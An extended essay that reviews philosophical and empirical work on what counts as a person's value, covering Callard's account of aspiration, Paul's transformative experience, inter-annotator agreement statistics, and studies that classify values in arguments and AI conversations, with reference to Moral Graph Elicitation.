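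Klingefjord and colleagues have a reply, which is that the screen sets aside the statement and keeps the value that led the person to it. In their example, two people may both say that flat organisations are good and hierarchies are bad. One wants to hear out people with little power. The other cares about efficiency and thinks, for reasons associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that large hierarchies waste resources. The slogan hides this difference, and separate cards would show it. (Efficiency is an odd choice, because most people want it for the sake of something else, and the instrumental test should exclude it.)

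The reply works well for someone who acts on her political views. Suppose a volunteer at a polling station says that everyone deserves a vote. When asked about her own choices, she says she looks for people about to leave because they brought the wrong papers. This answer is more informative than the slogan and may help an AI model advise a confused voter.

The method works less well for convictions that people have no occasion to act on. Most people today have never had to decide whether to own a slave or shelter someone escaping slavery. If the chatbot asked them what they pay attention to in choices guided by their opposition to slavery, they might talk about treating colleagues fairly. Their card would then be about fairness at work, and an AI model given only the card would not learn that they oppose slavery.

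### Is there a value behind the slogan?

The reply also assumes that the value came first. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, because people adopt ideologies out of peer pressure or to feel part of a shared cause. Edelman and colleagues say that "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may signal loyalty to a group or stand for a complex position on community safety or child welfare. How often a value underlies a slogan is an empirical question, and political scientists have argued about a version of it since the 1960s.

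Philip Converse argued in "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964) that few Americans derived their political opinions from general principles. In 1956, interviewers asked a national sample what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Converse classed only 2.5% as ideologues, who judged them by an abstract idea such as liberalism. Another 9% used such ideas without seeming to depend on them much. The largest category, 42%, talked mainly about which groups a party would help or harm. Converse also compared people's answers to the same policy questions over several years. The answers on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business looked as if a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else was answering at random.

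If Converse was right, many people who repeat slogans have no ideology behind them, so screening the slogans out often loses little. But his findings also give us less reason to expect that the slogans express a personal value, since many of his respondents seem to have had a group in mind. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that badly worded survey questions could explain much of the instability in people's answers, so their opinions may have been steadier than those answers.

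In "Values as Truisms" (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that people firmly hold ideals such as equality and helpfulness but have seldom thought about why, because hardly anyone challenges them. In their experiments, analysing their reasons for holding such values led people to change how important they said the values were, but not if the experimenters had first helped them develop supporting reasons.

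This is a problem for any interview that asks people to explain their values. Edelman expects someone with a real value to give several unconnected reasons for it. On Maio and Olson's account, people may have few reasons ready for ideals that almost everyone shares, so they could find the questions hardest to answer about the least controversial values. The interview may also change what it is meant to record. Many participants in the moral-graph trial said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The chatbot may have helped them notice something they already valued, or it may have helped them work out reasons for the first time. A card based on newly worked-out reasons could still be worth having, but it wouldn't show what had led the person to her slogan.

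Studies that follow the same people over time have had mixed results on whether values drive political positions or justify them. In American surveys from the 1990s, Paul Goren found that party loyalty shaped people's later support for principles such as equal opportunity, while the principles did little to shape their loyalty. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith reported in "Ideology Justifies Morality" (2019) that political ideology predicted people's later moral intuitions, such as those about loyalty and authority, better than the intuitions predicted ideology. In British data from 1991 to 2007, however, Geoffrey Evans and Anja Neundorf (2020) found that beliefs about equality and free enterprise were more stable than party loyalty and influenced it much more than it influenced them.

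These studies measured agreement with general statements, not what people attend to in their own choices, so they don't show that the values on the cards are rationalisations. But they mean we can't assume a person's politics came from the value she describes when a chatbot asks about them. The woman in the published interview was a Christian when she was pro-choice, so "Religious Adherence" alone can't explain why she came to think abortion is murder.

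An interviewer could apply the instrumental test to the slogan. Suppose a man says "Defund the police" and explains that he wants his neighbours to be safe when officers stop them. The interviewer could ask whether he would drop the demand if better training made them just as safe. If he would, the demand was a means to their safety, and the card can record his concern for his neighbours without losing much. If he wouldn't, he may think armed patrols are wrong in themselves, or he may not want to break with his friends. The interviewer would have to ask which, and only the second reason would justify leaving the slogan out.

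## Can a person hold a value they are still trying to acquire?

People sometimes answer an interviewer with a value they only hope to have, although looking for the value behind a slogan assumes that something already matters to the speaker. Suppose a student says she values classical music, then admits that symphonies bore her and that she has signed up for a class to change this. She isn't lying, but it would be odd to say she loves classical music.

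The philosopher Agnes Callard would call the student an aspirant. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes people who work to care about something new before they fully understand what is good about it. Her standard for having a value, given in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), adopts Scheffler's list of four states but requires a person to regard her belief and motives, and not only her emotions, as warranted. The states must also inform each other, as when someone's pleasure in a painting's composition helps her see why it is good. The student has the belief and not much else, so by this standard she doesn't value music yet.

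### Two students in a music class

*Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) retells an example from the book about two students, whom Katsafanas names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants the grade too, but she would turn down any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. She may still have to promise herself chocolate to keep listening a bit longer, which a music lover wouldn't need to do.

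It is hard to state Jane's reason for listening to tonight's symphony. If she said she was listening for the sake of the music, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she said it was for the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. Callard proposes that Jane acts on a single reason with two "faces". One reflects what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and the other what would move the person she is trying to become. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, from a Greek word for anticipation. According to her earlier paper *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone who acts on such a reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

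This awareness separates aspiration from self-deception. Jane would readily say that she is missing something, whereas a man who has convinced himself that he loves opera sees nothing left to learn. Callard also distinguishes trying from pretending. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, illustrates the distinction with someone who acts as if yoga relaxed her until, perhaps, it does.

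Ambitious people, by contrast, already have the value they are pursuing. Someone who wants to become a surgeon for the salary knows what she hopes to get and already cares about it. Callard argues that a would-be gangster can only be ambitious, because being a gangster offers money and power but no further good he could come to appreciate. Thomason worries that this moralises the idea of a good. The singer Lemmy Kilmister said in 1975 that his band Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and a band could work towards that as patiently as Jane works at symphonies. Thomason's worry seems right for an account of what people value, because if people can hold values they ought not to hold, they can presumably also try to acquire them.

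Callard also contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. While visiting relatives in Hungary, Callard gave up vegetarianism because refusing their food conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She tried to enjoy the meat, but she knew from the start what the change was for. By contrast, when she began a doctorate in classics, she could have said only that she wanted something like "a fulfilling life".

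### Choosing a life one cannot yet judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether anyone can make such choices rationally. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, hearing others describe durian doesn't tell someone what it tastes like or how much she would value the taste. Others change a person's core preferences. Falling in love for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, can do both.

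Paul's central case is having a first child. To compare expected utilities, a woman must put a figure on how good life as a parent would be for her. Paul argues that she can't do this because she can't know what that life would be like, and Villiger (2024) says that rational decision-making then "runs into a dead end". Parenthood may also change how much she values everything else, so it is unclear whether she should use her present utilities or her later ones. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that any answer arbitrarily favours either her present self or her future self.

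On Paul's account, the woman can still choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become, which *Choosing to be changed* calls choosing on the basis of revelation. Callard objects that this reason is too general, because a wish for new preferences is as good a reason to emigrate as to have a child. People who want a child usually want a child specifically.

Callard's main reply is that Paul looks for rationality in the wrong place. According to *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the assumption that deliberation ends in one simple decision, after which the change takes its own course. Prospective parents imagine having children, read about it, and watch other people's children with their own future in mind. They may have a "let's go for it" moment, but it comes partway through a longer process of gradually understanding more of what they are aiming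 at.

This works better for music than for parenthood. Jane can stop after any symphony, and each one gives her a little more evidence about whether to go on. A woman can look after her nieces for years and still, if Paul is right, not know what it is like to have a child of her own, and once she has one she can't go back. Callard explains how the woman could come to want a child for good reasons, but Paul can still ask how she should weigh the choice when she makes it.

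Another reply, proposed by Richard Pettigrew, is that the woman can treat the unknown value of parenthood as one more uncertainty. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected utility is then 7, and she can compare that with the expected utility of a childless life. The probabilities would have to come largely from other people's experience, and Paul thinks that relying on them would mean setting aside her own perspective on her future. But people can draw on imagination as well as statistics. *Experience Transformation and Imagination* argues that Paul's strict definition yields a strong conclusion but neglects how people can train their ability to imagine themselves in new situations.

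### Does aspiration need its own kind of reason?

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he denies that we need proleptic reasons to explain it. He once detested running, although he liked being outside, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. He made himself keep running and came to love it for its own sake. At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and their balance changed as running became easier and he noticed more in it.

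Katsafanas also denies that Jane's two-faced reason is unusual. A skilled athlete wants to win, but only against opponents who might beat him, and a proper description of him must include both wishes. Jane's vagueness about her goal is common too. She can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to understand why, which Katsafanas considers a perfectly intelligible reason.

Callard could answer that his running began as self-cultivation, since it served things he already liked. Her own example is Bill, who takes a music class, buys a symphony subscription and listens to a piece every night. He doesn't expect this to reduce his stress or make him seem sophisticated, and it takes time and money from his other projects. But few people may be like Bill. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants are "curiously anhedonic", because they respect their pursuits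 but have no desire to engage in them. A more typical student might have loved four minutes of Mahler in a film and wanted to know whether there was more. Callard allows for some early appreciation, but compares it to the support a person gets from swamp mud.

The disagreement matters more for the theory of reasons than for identifying people's values. Callard and Katsafanas can agree that Jane doesn't yet love music for its own sake and that she differs from Brad.

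### How the tests treat Jane

Lewis would say that Jane already values symphonies, because she wants to want to hear them. Scheffler and Anderson would say that she doesn't, because she lacks the emotions they think valuing requires. She resembles the retired teacher who believes in adult literacy without caring about it, except that Jane minds not caring and is working to change that.

The instrumental test gives different answers depending on which result the interviewer guarantees. If both students were guaranteed an A, Brad would stop listening and Jane would carry on. But if Jane were guaranteed to wake up tomorrow with a deep love of music, she would probably drop the class and buy concert tickets, because only the class is a means for her. An interviewer who asked only about the class would group her with Edelman's driver, especially as she keeps checking whether it is working. Callard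 expects this of aspirants, describing them as self-critical and sensitive to other people's views of their progress.

Edelman's requirement of an established policy is harder for Jane to meet. In an early draft in Values-Based Data Science & Design, he writes that such policies have "won a competition" for a person's attention. Without the chocolate, Jane would attend to something other than music on most evenings.

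The draft also describes Brenda, who is watching a bird on the feeder over her morning tea when she suddenly sees it as sharing her project of exploring what it is like to be alive. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to repeat it. Edelman therefore doesn't count the experience among her policies, though he expects people like her to learn in time to live by such experiences.

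Brenda has felt what matters but has no way of living by it, while Jane has a routine of listening but doesn't feel much yet. A survey of established policies would omit both of them, and designers who asked experienced concertgoers would learn little about what beginners need.

### Admired people and wiser values

Moral Graph Elicitation makes it easier for people like Jane to express a value they are still trying to acquire, because the chatbot can ask about someone they admire. Jane might describe an aunt who listens for the moment the oboe takes over the tune from the violins. Jane's card could then list that moment, even though she has never managed to hear it herself.

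This fits awkwardly with the view of Klingefjord and colleagues that people learn what to attend to only by living by a value. If they are right, Jane should be able to give only a vague account of what her aunt does. A precise answer might mean that she has begun to hear these things herself, or that she got it from the programme notes. The finished card looks the same in either case, because it doesn't record which question produced it. The role-model question also won't help someone who wants to appreciate something that nobody around her appreciates. Katsafanas points out that Callard's examples all involve people with clear models to follow.

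When participants judge which of two values is wiser, they can also endorse one they don't live by. Klingefjord and colleagues report that people could assess a change from one value to another without having lived through it. Paul's argument doesn't directly count against this, because participants only compare the two values and don't have to know what living by the new one is like.

But the comparison suits self-cultivation better than aspiration. When GPT-4 writes a story about a change of values, it first identifies something meaningful that the old and new values are both about, then explains what the new value clarifies. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid mere "shifts in focus", in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. Bill's turn to music, as Callard describes it, is such a shift. A mother who replaces strict rules with patience has not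 shifted focus, since she wanted her son to do well all along.

### Aspiring or only professing

The best evidence that Jane is aspiring is that she would not be satisfied with a reputation or a grade that left her as bored as before. Someone who professes a love of music to impress his colleagues would be satisfied if they all believed him. We can also ask, as ACT therapists do, whether she would go on if nobody could know. Thomason notes that people are under pressure to have certain aspirations, and that someone who eats kale may care about being healthy or only about looking healthy.

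An interviewer could then ask whether a pottery class would do just as well. If it would, Jane probably values learning new things, a value she already has. Callard says a person who moves from classics to music to romance is drifting, though she makes an exception for undergraduates, whose colleges give them time to find out what they are aspiring to.

We would learn more from a second interview some months later, when Jane may no longer need the chocolate and her reasons may be less vague. Callard's wish for a fulfilling life gave way to gratitude towards the scribes who had copied the ancient texts and a sense of responsibility for keeping those texts available. Under Edelman's questions, classics would probably not have qualified as one of her values until that change had happened.

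Success can't be the criterion, however, because Jane might work at music for a year, still be bored, and have been aspiring all the same. Thomason also describes someone who acquires a value without aiming at it. She gets up early because it is the only time she can exercise, and finds after a while that she has become a morning person and can say what is good about it. How Jane responds to a lack of progress is therefore more informative than whether she makes any. If she asks her teacher what she is missing, or tries Haydn after giving up on Bruckner, she is treating her boredom as a problem, which someone who only wants to be thought musical has no need to solve.

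Asking Jane may not settle whether she already values music. Thomason says that a beginner at yoga can find it hard to tell whether she feels relaxed or is just telling herself so. An interviewer who is unsure could write on the card that Jane is learning to appreciate music, and list what she listens for now separately from what her aunt listens for. A chatbot that mistook the aunt's habits for Jane's might recommend a four-hour opera, when Jane would get more from a ten-minute piece and some advice on what to listen for.

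## Do people and classifiers agree on what counts as a value?

Two interviewers could talk to Jane and disagree about whether classical music is one of her values. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot makes this decision. In studies of values in large collections of text, paid annotators or software make it. The results are only as good as these judgements, so it matters whether different judges would agree.

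Suppose an employee says, "I always hand in my reports a day early." This may not express a value, since it could be a habit or a preference for quiet Fridays. If it does express one, the value could be ambition, reliability or consideration for colleagues. Judges who agree on reliability could still disagree about whether she cares about it for its own sake or only because she is afraid of her boss. Most research has measured agreement about which value a text expresses. There is less evidence on whether judges agree that a text expresses a value at all, and very little on whether they agree that someone holds the value for its own sake.

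### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, Ana and Ben might separately judge whether statements express values. They start with 100 opening answers from interviews, about half of which seem to express values, and then judge 100 finished values cards, nearly all of which seem to.

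| | Opening answers | Finished cards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "value" | 45 | 88 |
| Only Ana says "value" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben says "value" | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says "value" | 45 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement we would expect by chance, $p_e$:

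$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find $p_e$, we suppose that each judge labels cards "value" as often as before, but at random. Each judge labels 93% of the finished cards "value", so they would agree by chance on 87% of them (0.93² + 0.07²). They actually agree on 90%, which is 3 percentage points above chance out of a possible 13, giving a kappa of 0.23.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, allows for missing answers and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for three or more judges.

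The gap between raw and corrected agreement can be just as large in real data. Sorensen and colleagues had three annotators judge whether 698 values, rights and duties were relevant to the situations they accompanied. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 89.5% agreement, because the annotators called nearly everything relevant. They agreed less often (86.0%) about whether the model had correctly labelled an item as supporting or opposing the action, yet kappa was higher, at 0.345. The data contain so few irrelevant items that they hardly test whether the annotators could recognise one, so the low kappa for relevance doesn't prove that the annotators were careless.

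### Which value lies behind an argument

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) was the first large attempt to have software find the values that arguments appeal to. Its list of 54 values comes mostly from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose definition counts security and independence as values but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. Three crowdworkers checked each of 5,270 arguments for all 54 values, making about 850,000 judgements in total. For example, they applied the labels "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible" to the argument that austerity will reduce a country's deficit.

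The crowdworkers' alpha averaged about 0.49 across the values, which is below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which reuses the data, they spent an average of only 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value. The instructions told them to choose between one and five values for each argument. Since they could not answer "none", we can't tell from the labels whether they would have agreed that an argument expressed a value at all.

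Researchers usually score classifiers on such data with F1, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's labels that match the annotators' labels) and recall (the share of the annotators' labels that the classifier finds). A perfect score is 1. The first classifiers that Kiesel and colleagues tried scored 0.25 on average and 0.81 at best. Rare values help to explain the low average. A program that attached "Be just" to all 5,020 American arguments would score 0.40, because that value applies to 25% of them. Doing the same with "Be neat and tidy", which applies to about ten, would score 0.004.

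A larger dataset led to better scores. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes 9,324 arguments from sources that include newspaper editorials, an Islamic religious text and a European Union consultation. Three crowdworkers again labelled each argument. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition in which 39 teams used this data to identify 20 broader categories of value. The best system had an overall F1 of 0.56. Scores reached 0.87 for protecting nature, but no higher than 0.39 for hedonism or humility. In a 2024 competition on sentences from news articles and political manifestos in nine languages, the winning score was about 0.39, but the tasks differ too much to call this a decline.

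These scores measure how well classifiers reproduce the annotators' labels, and the annotators often disagreed. The labels also describe arguments, not the people who wrote them. Most of the arguments come from a project that paid crowdworkers to write one argument for a proposal and one against it. The same person may have argued for austerity by appealing to responsibility and against it by appealing to equality, without caring about either value.

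The names of the 54 values don't show whether people hold them for their own sake. The names follow a distinction made by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who called ways of behaving "instrumental" values and desirable end states "terminal" values. Kiesel and colleagues begin the names of instrumental values with "be" and those of terminal values with "have". This makes "have wealth" terminal and "be loving" and "be just" instrumental, even though most people want wealth for what it can buy, and a mother doesn't usually love her son in order to get something else. Annotators could agree perfectly on these labels without considering whether anyone would pass the instrumental test.

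### Moral content on Twitter

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues published in 2020, did let annotators mark a tweet as non-moral. At least three trained annotators read each of its 35,108 tweets, on topics such as the Black Lives Matter movement and Hurricane Sandy. They looked for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), each with a positive and a negative form. Hoover and colleagues reported both Fleiss' kappa and a version adjusted for how common each label is, because kappa can be low for a rare label even if annotators seldom disagree about it. Kiesel and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to sort arguments by the same five concerns, in which people agreed poorly because the concerns were too vague.

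Language models now do this kind of labelling about as well as people. In 2025, Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 human annotators on more than 100,000 texts. Skorski and Landowska treated disagreement between annotators as part of the data instead of taking the majority's answer as correct. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators and missed moral content much less often than people did.

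Identifying which value a sentence expresses still seems harder than detecting whether it expresses one. In 2026, Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso trained small classifiers on about 74,000 English sentences from the 2024 competition. Their F1 was about 0.74 for detecting whether a sentence expressed any value, but averaged only 0.33 for identifying which of 19 values it expressed. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because most of the 19 values are rare. Larger models might also do better at both tasks. Neither task requires judging whether anyone holds the value for its own sake.

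People can also learn to apply a list of values consistently if they study it together. In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from a dataset that Anthropic had released for training chatbots on human preferences, and reached an alpha of 0.85 after several rounds of discussion and practice. Strangers given the same list might not apply it consistently.

Using broader categories is another way to increase agreement. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) labelled Dutch citizens' reasons for their votes on energy policy with the 54 values, then grouped the values into 20 categories to make the analysis manageable. If one annotator chose "be helpful" and another chose "be loving", they would still agree on the category. Values cards are meant to make finer distinctions, such as between several kinds of honesty, so we should expect judges to find it harder to agree about them.

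### Values in conversations with Claude

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had Anthropic's model Claude read 308,210 of its own conversations with users and name the values that each side expressed. Claude named each value in one to four words instead of choosing from a fixed list. This produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users.

The researchers found no values from the user in 54.9% of conversations and no values from Claude in 1.4%. They counted values that Claude merely implied but, to protect privacy, counted users' values only if stated explicitly. So even within one study, the counting rules heavily affected whether a conversation was recorded as containing a value.

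The study also defines a value broadly, as any consideration about what is good or worth doing that appears to influence a response. The most common values among users were authenticity, efficiency and clarity. The instrumental test would exclude many of these. For example, someone who asks for a clearer email probably wants clarity so that her colleague will understand it. The broad definition suits the study's aim, which was to describe what guides conversations rather than what people care about for its own sake. But its counts don't measure how often people express values in the narrower sense.

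Six people checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The values listed for Claude matched human judgement in 98.8% of cases (79 of 80), and those listed for users in 93.8% (75 of 80). The checkers thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning went too far or not far enough, so two people who would have written quite different lists could both have accepted Claude's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the six agreed with each other.

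Some cases puzzled the checkers. For example, if a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, religious devotion shapes the text, but it is debatable whether devotion is one of Claude's values. The same question arises for the paid writers who argued both sides of an issue.

### Inferring a value from choices

AI assistants often have to work out what matters to people from their choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models infer a person's values or the superficial features that happen to accompany them. In one example, a user repeatedly chooses an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The researchers then swap the superficial features, and the model has to predict whether this user would prefer a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that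 corrects errors and adapts.

The nine models tested predicted the choice that fitted the value only 30% of the time on average, and every one scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

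It is less clear that the models were wrong, because the user's earlier choices could equally well reflect concern about harm or a liking for tools that adapt. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. Their checks with people don't give a human score to compare with the models' scores, because the participants had more information. People who knew which value the user held predicted her choice in 91% of 200 trials, and people who knew what each option stood for matched the options correctly in 98% of 210. Models also did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, which suggests that their main difficulty was working out which value might explain a series of choices.

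The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether people can tell values from mere preferences. Crowdworkers read definitions of both and rated pairs such as formal and informal address on a scale from deep value to shallow preference. Excluding ratings at the midpoint, they agreed with the researchers' classification 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was 90% for the preferences that the researchers kept, but the researchers had kept only those that raters on average considered shallow. Neither figure measures how well the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

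### When people say that someone values something

Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder studied how people ordinarily use the word "values" in "The Ordinary Concept of Valuing" (2009). In one story, George lives in a racist culture and believes that he ought to advance the interests of his own race. But he feels guilty when he harms people of other races, and the guilt sometimes leads him to promote equality. He wishes he could stop. In a second version, George believes in racial equality but feels drawn to discriminate, and wishes he didn't.

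In both versions, Watson's early theory implies that George values what he believes in and not what he is drawn to. Lewis would agree, since George doesn't want the desire he has. Neither theory gives a reason to treat the two versions differently, but participants were more willing to say that the first George valued equality than that the second valued discrimination. They seemed to attribute a value more readily when they thought it was good.

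Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe found the same pattern in 2015 with materials from the earlier research. Their result supports the original finding, although Knobe worked on both papers. They explain the pattern by a common belief that everyone has a "true self" drawn towards what is morally good. If they are right, people think that George's guilt about harming others comes from deep inside him, but that his pull towards discrimination doesn't.

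Researchers disagree about what the finding means. Knobe, in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, argues that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand each other. Critics accept that people answer differently but deny that the idea of valuing is partly moral. One alternative explanation is that people interpret others charitably, so when someone's attitudes conflict, they assume whatever about the rest of his character makes him most decent and reasonable. Another is that a general bias affects how people judge each other's mental states. In that case, similar differences should appear when people attribute desires and moral beliefs, and some evidence suggests they do.

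However this dispute is settled, people judging values cards might be influenced by their own values. In a separate paper, Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that liberals and conservatives disagreed about which side of a conflicted person was his true self, in line with their own values. Similarly, someone who dislikes organised religion might suspect that a churchgoer only wants approval, yet readily believe that a food bank volunteer acts for the sake of the hungry.

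### Endorsing a card

The published evidence on Moral Graph Elicitation is mostly about whether participants felt the results represented them. After the software merged matching cards, 95% of participants felt their merged card represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues think they could raise this to 99%.

The written criteria for merging cards are strict. People following the two cards must attend to exactly the same things, and both cards' authors must be willing to treat any difference between them as an oversight. The software must have merged roughly 400 cards into others to reach the final 85 values. But it showed a participant the matching card before she had seen the one written for her, so she could say whether the match represented what she cared about, but couldn't compare the two cards and notice what was missing.

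People often accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch but told them it was an individual assessment. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. A values card is more specific than Forer's sketch, but a line about noticing how other people feel might appeal to most participants. We would learn more from the 95% figure if we knew how many people also felt well represented by a card chosen at random.

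Even a well-designed test of this kind would measure endorsement, meaning whether a person accepts a description of herself. To measure agreement, at least two judges would have to classify the same thing without seeing each other's answers. The employee with the strict boss, for example, might fully endorse a card about precise phrasings even if every judge who read his interview concluded that he only wanted to keep his job. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often judges would agree with the chatbot about whether a policy is constitutive.

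### Measuring agreement about what is constitutive

Researchers could get this figure from interviews like those they have already run. They might select 300 policies, including some that the chatbot discarded, and show trained judges the conversation behind each one, but not the card or the chatbot's verdict. Each judge would decide separately whether the participant regards the policy as part of living well, treats it only as a means, or hasn't said enough to tell. The judges' alpha would measure how consistently people apply the definition, and the researchers could then compare the judges' decisions with the chatbot's.

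The sample needs to include the discarded policies as well as the finished cards. If half the 300 policies are constitutive and two judges agree about 80% of them, kappa is 0.60, with a margin of error of about 0.09. If 95% are constitutive and the judges agree about 94%, kappa is 0.37, with a margin of about 0.28. A study that used only finished cards could therefore report a high percentage of agreement without showing that the judges did much better than chance.

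The researchers should also ask participants whether they would still follow each policy if all its results were guaranteed anyway, and ask again a few weeks later. If the judges agreed with each other but not with the participants, they might have learned a shared way of reading transcripts that had little to do with what people care about. If participants changed their own answers, we could hardly expect the judges to match them more consistently than they matched themselves, though some participants' values might really have changed, as with the man who came to love running.

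Researchers could check for the effect that Knobe and Roedder found by writing some conversations in two versions that differ only in their moral or political content. For example, a father in one version could look for chances to share his faith with his children, while a father in the other looks for chances to help them question the faith he grew up in. Both fathers would give the same answers about guaranteed results. If religious judges called only the first father's policy constitutive and secular judges called only the second's constitutive, they would be disagreeing about religion, not about means and ends.
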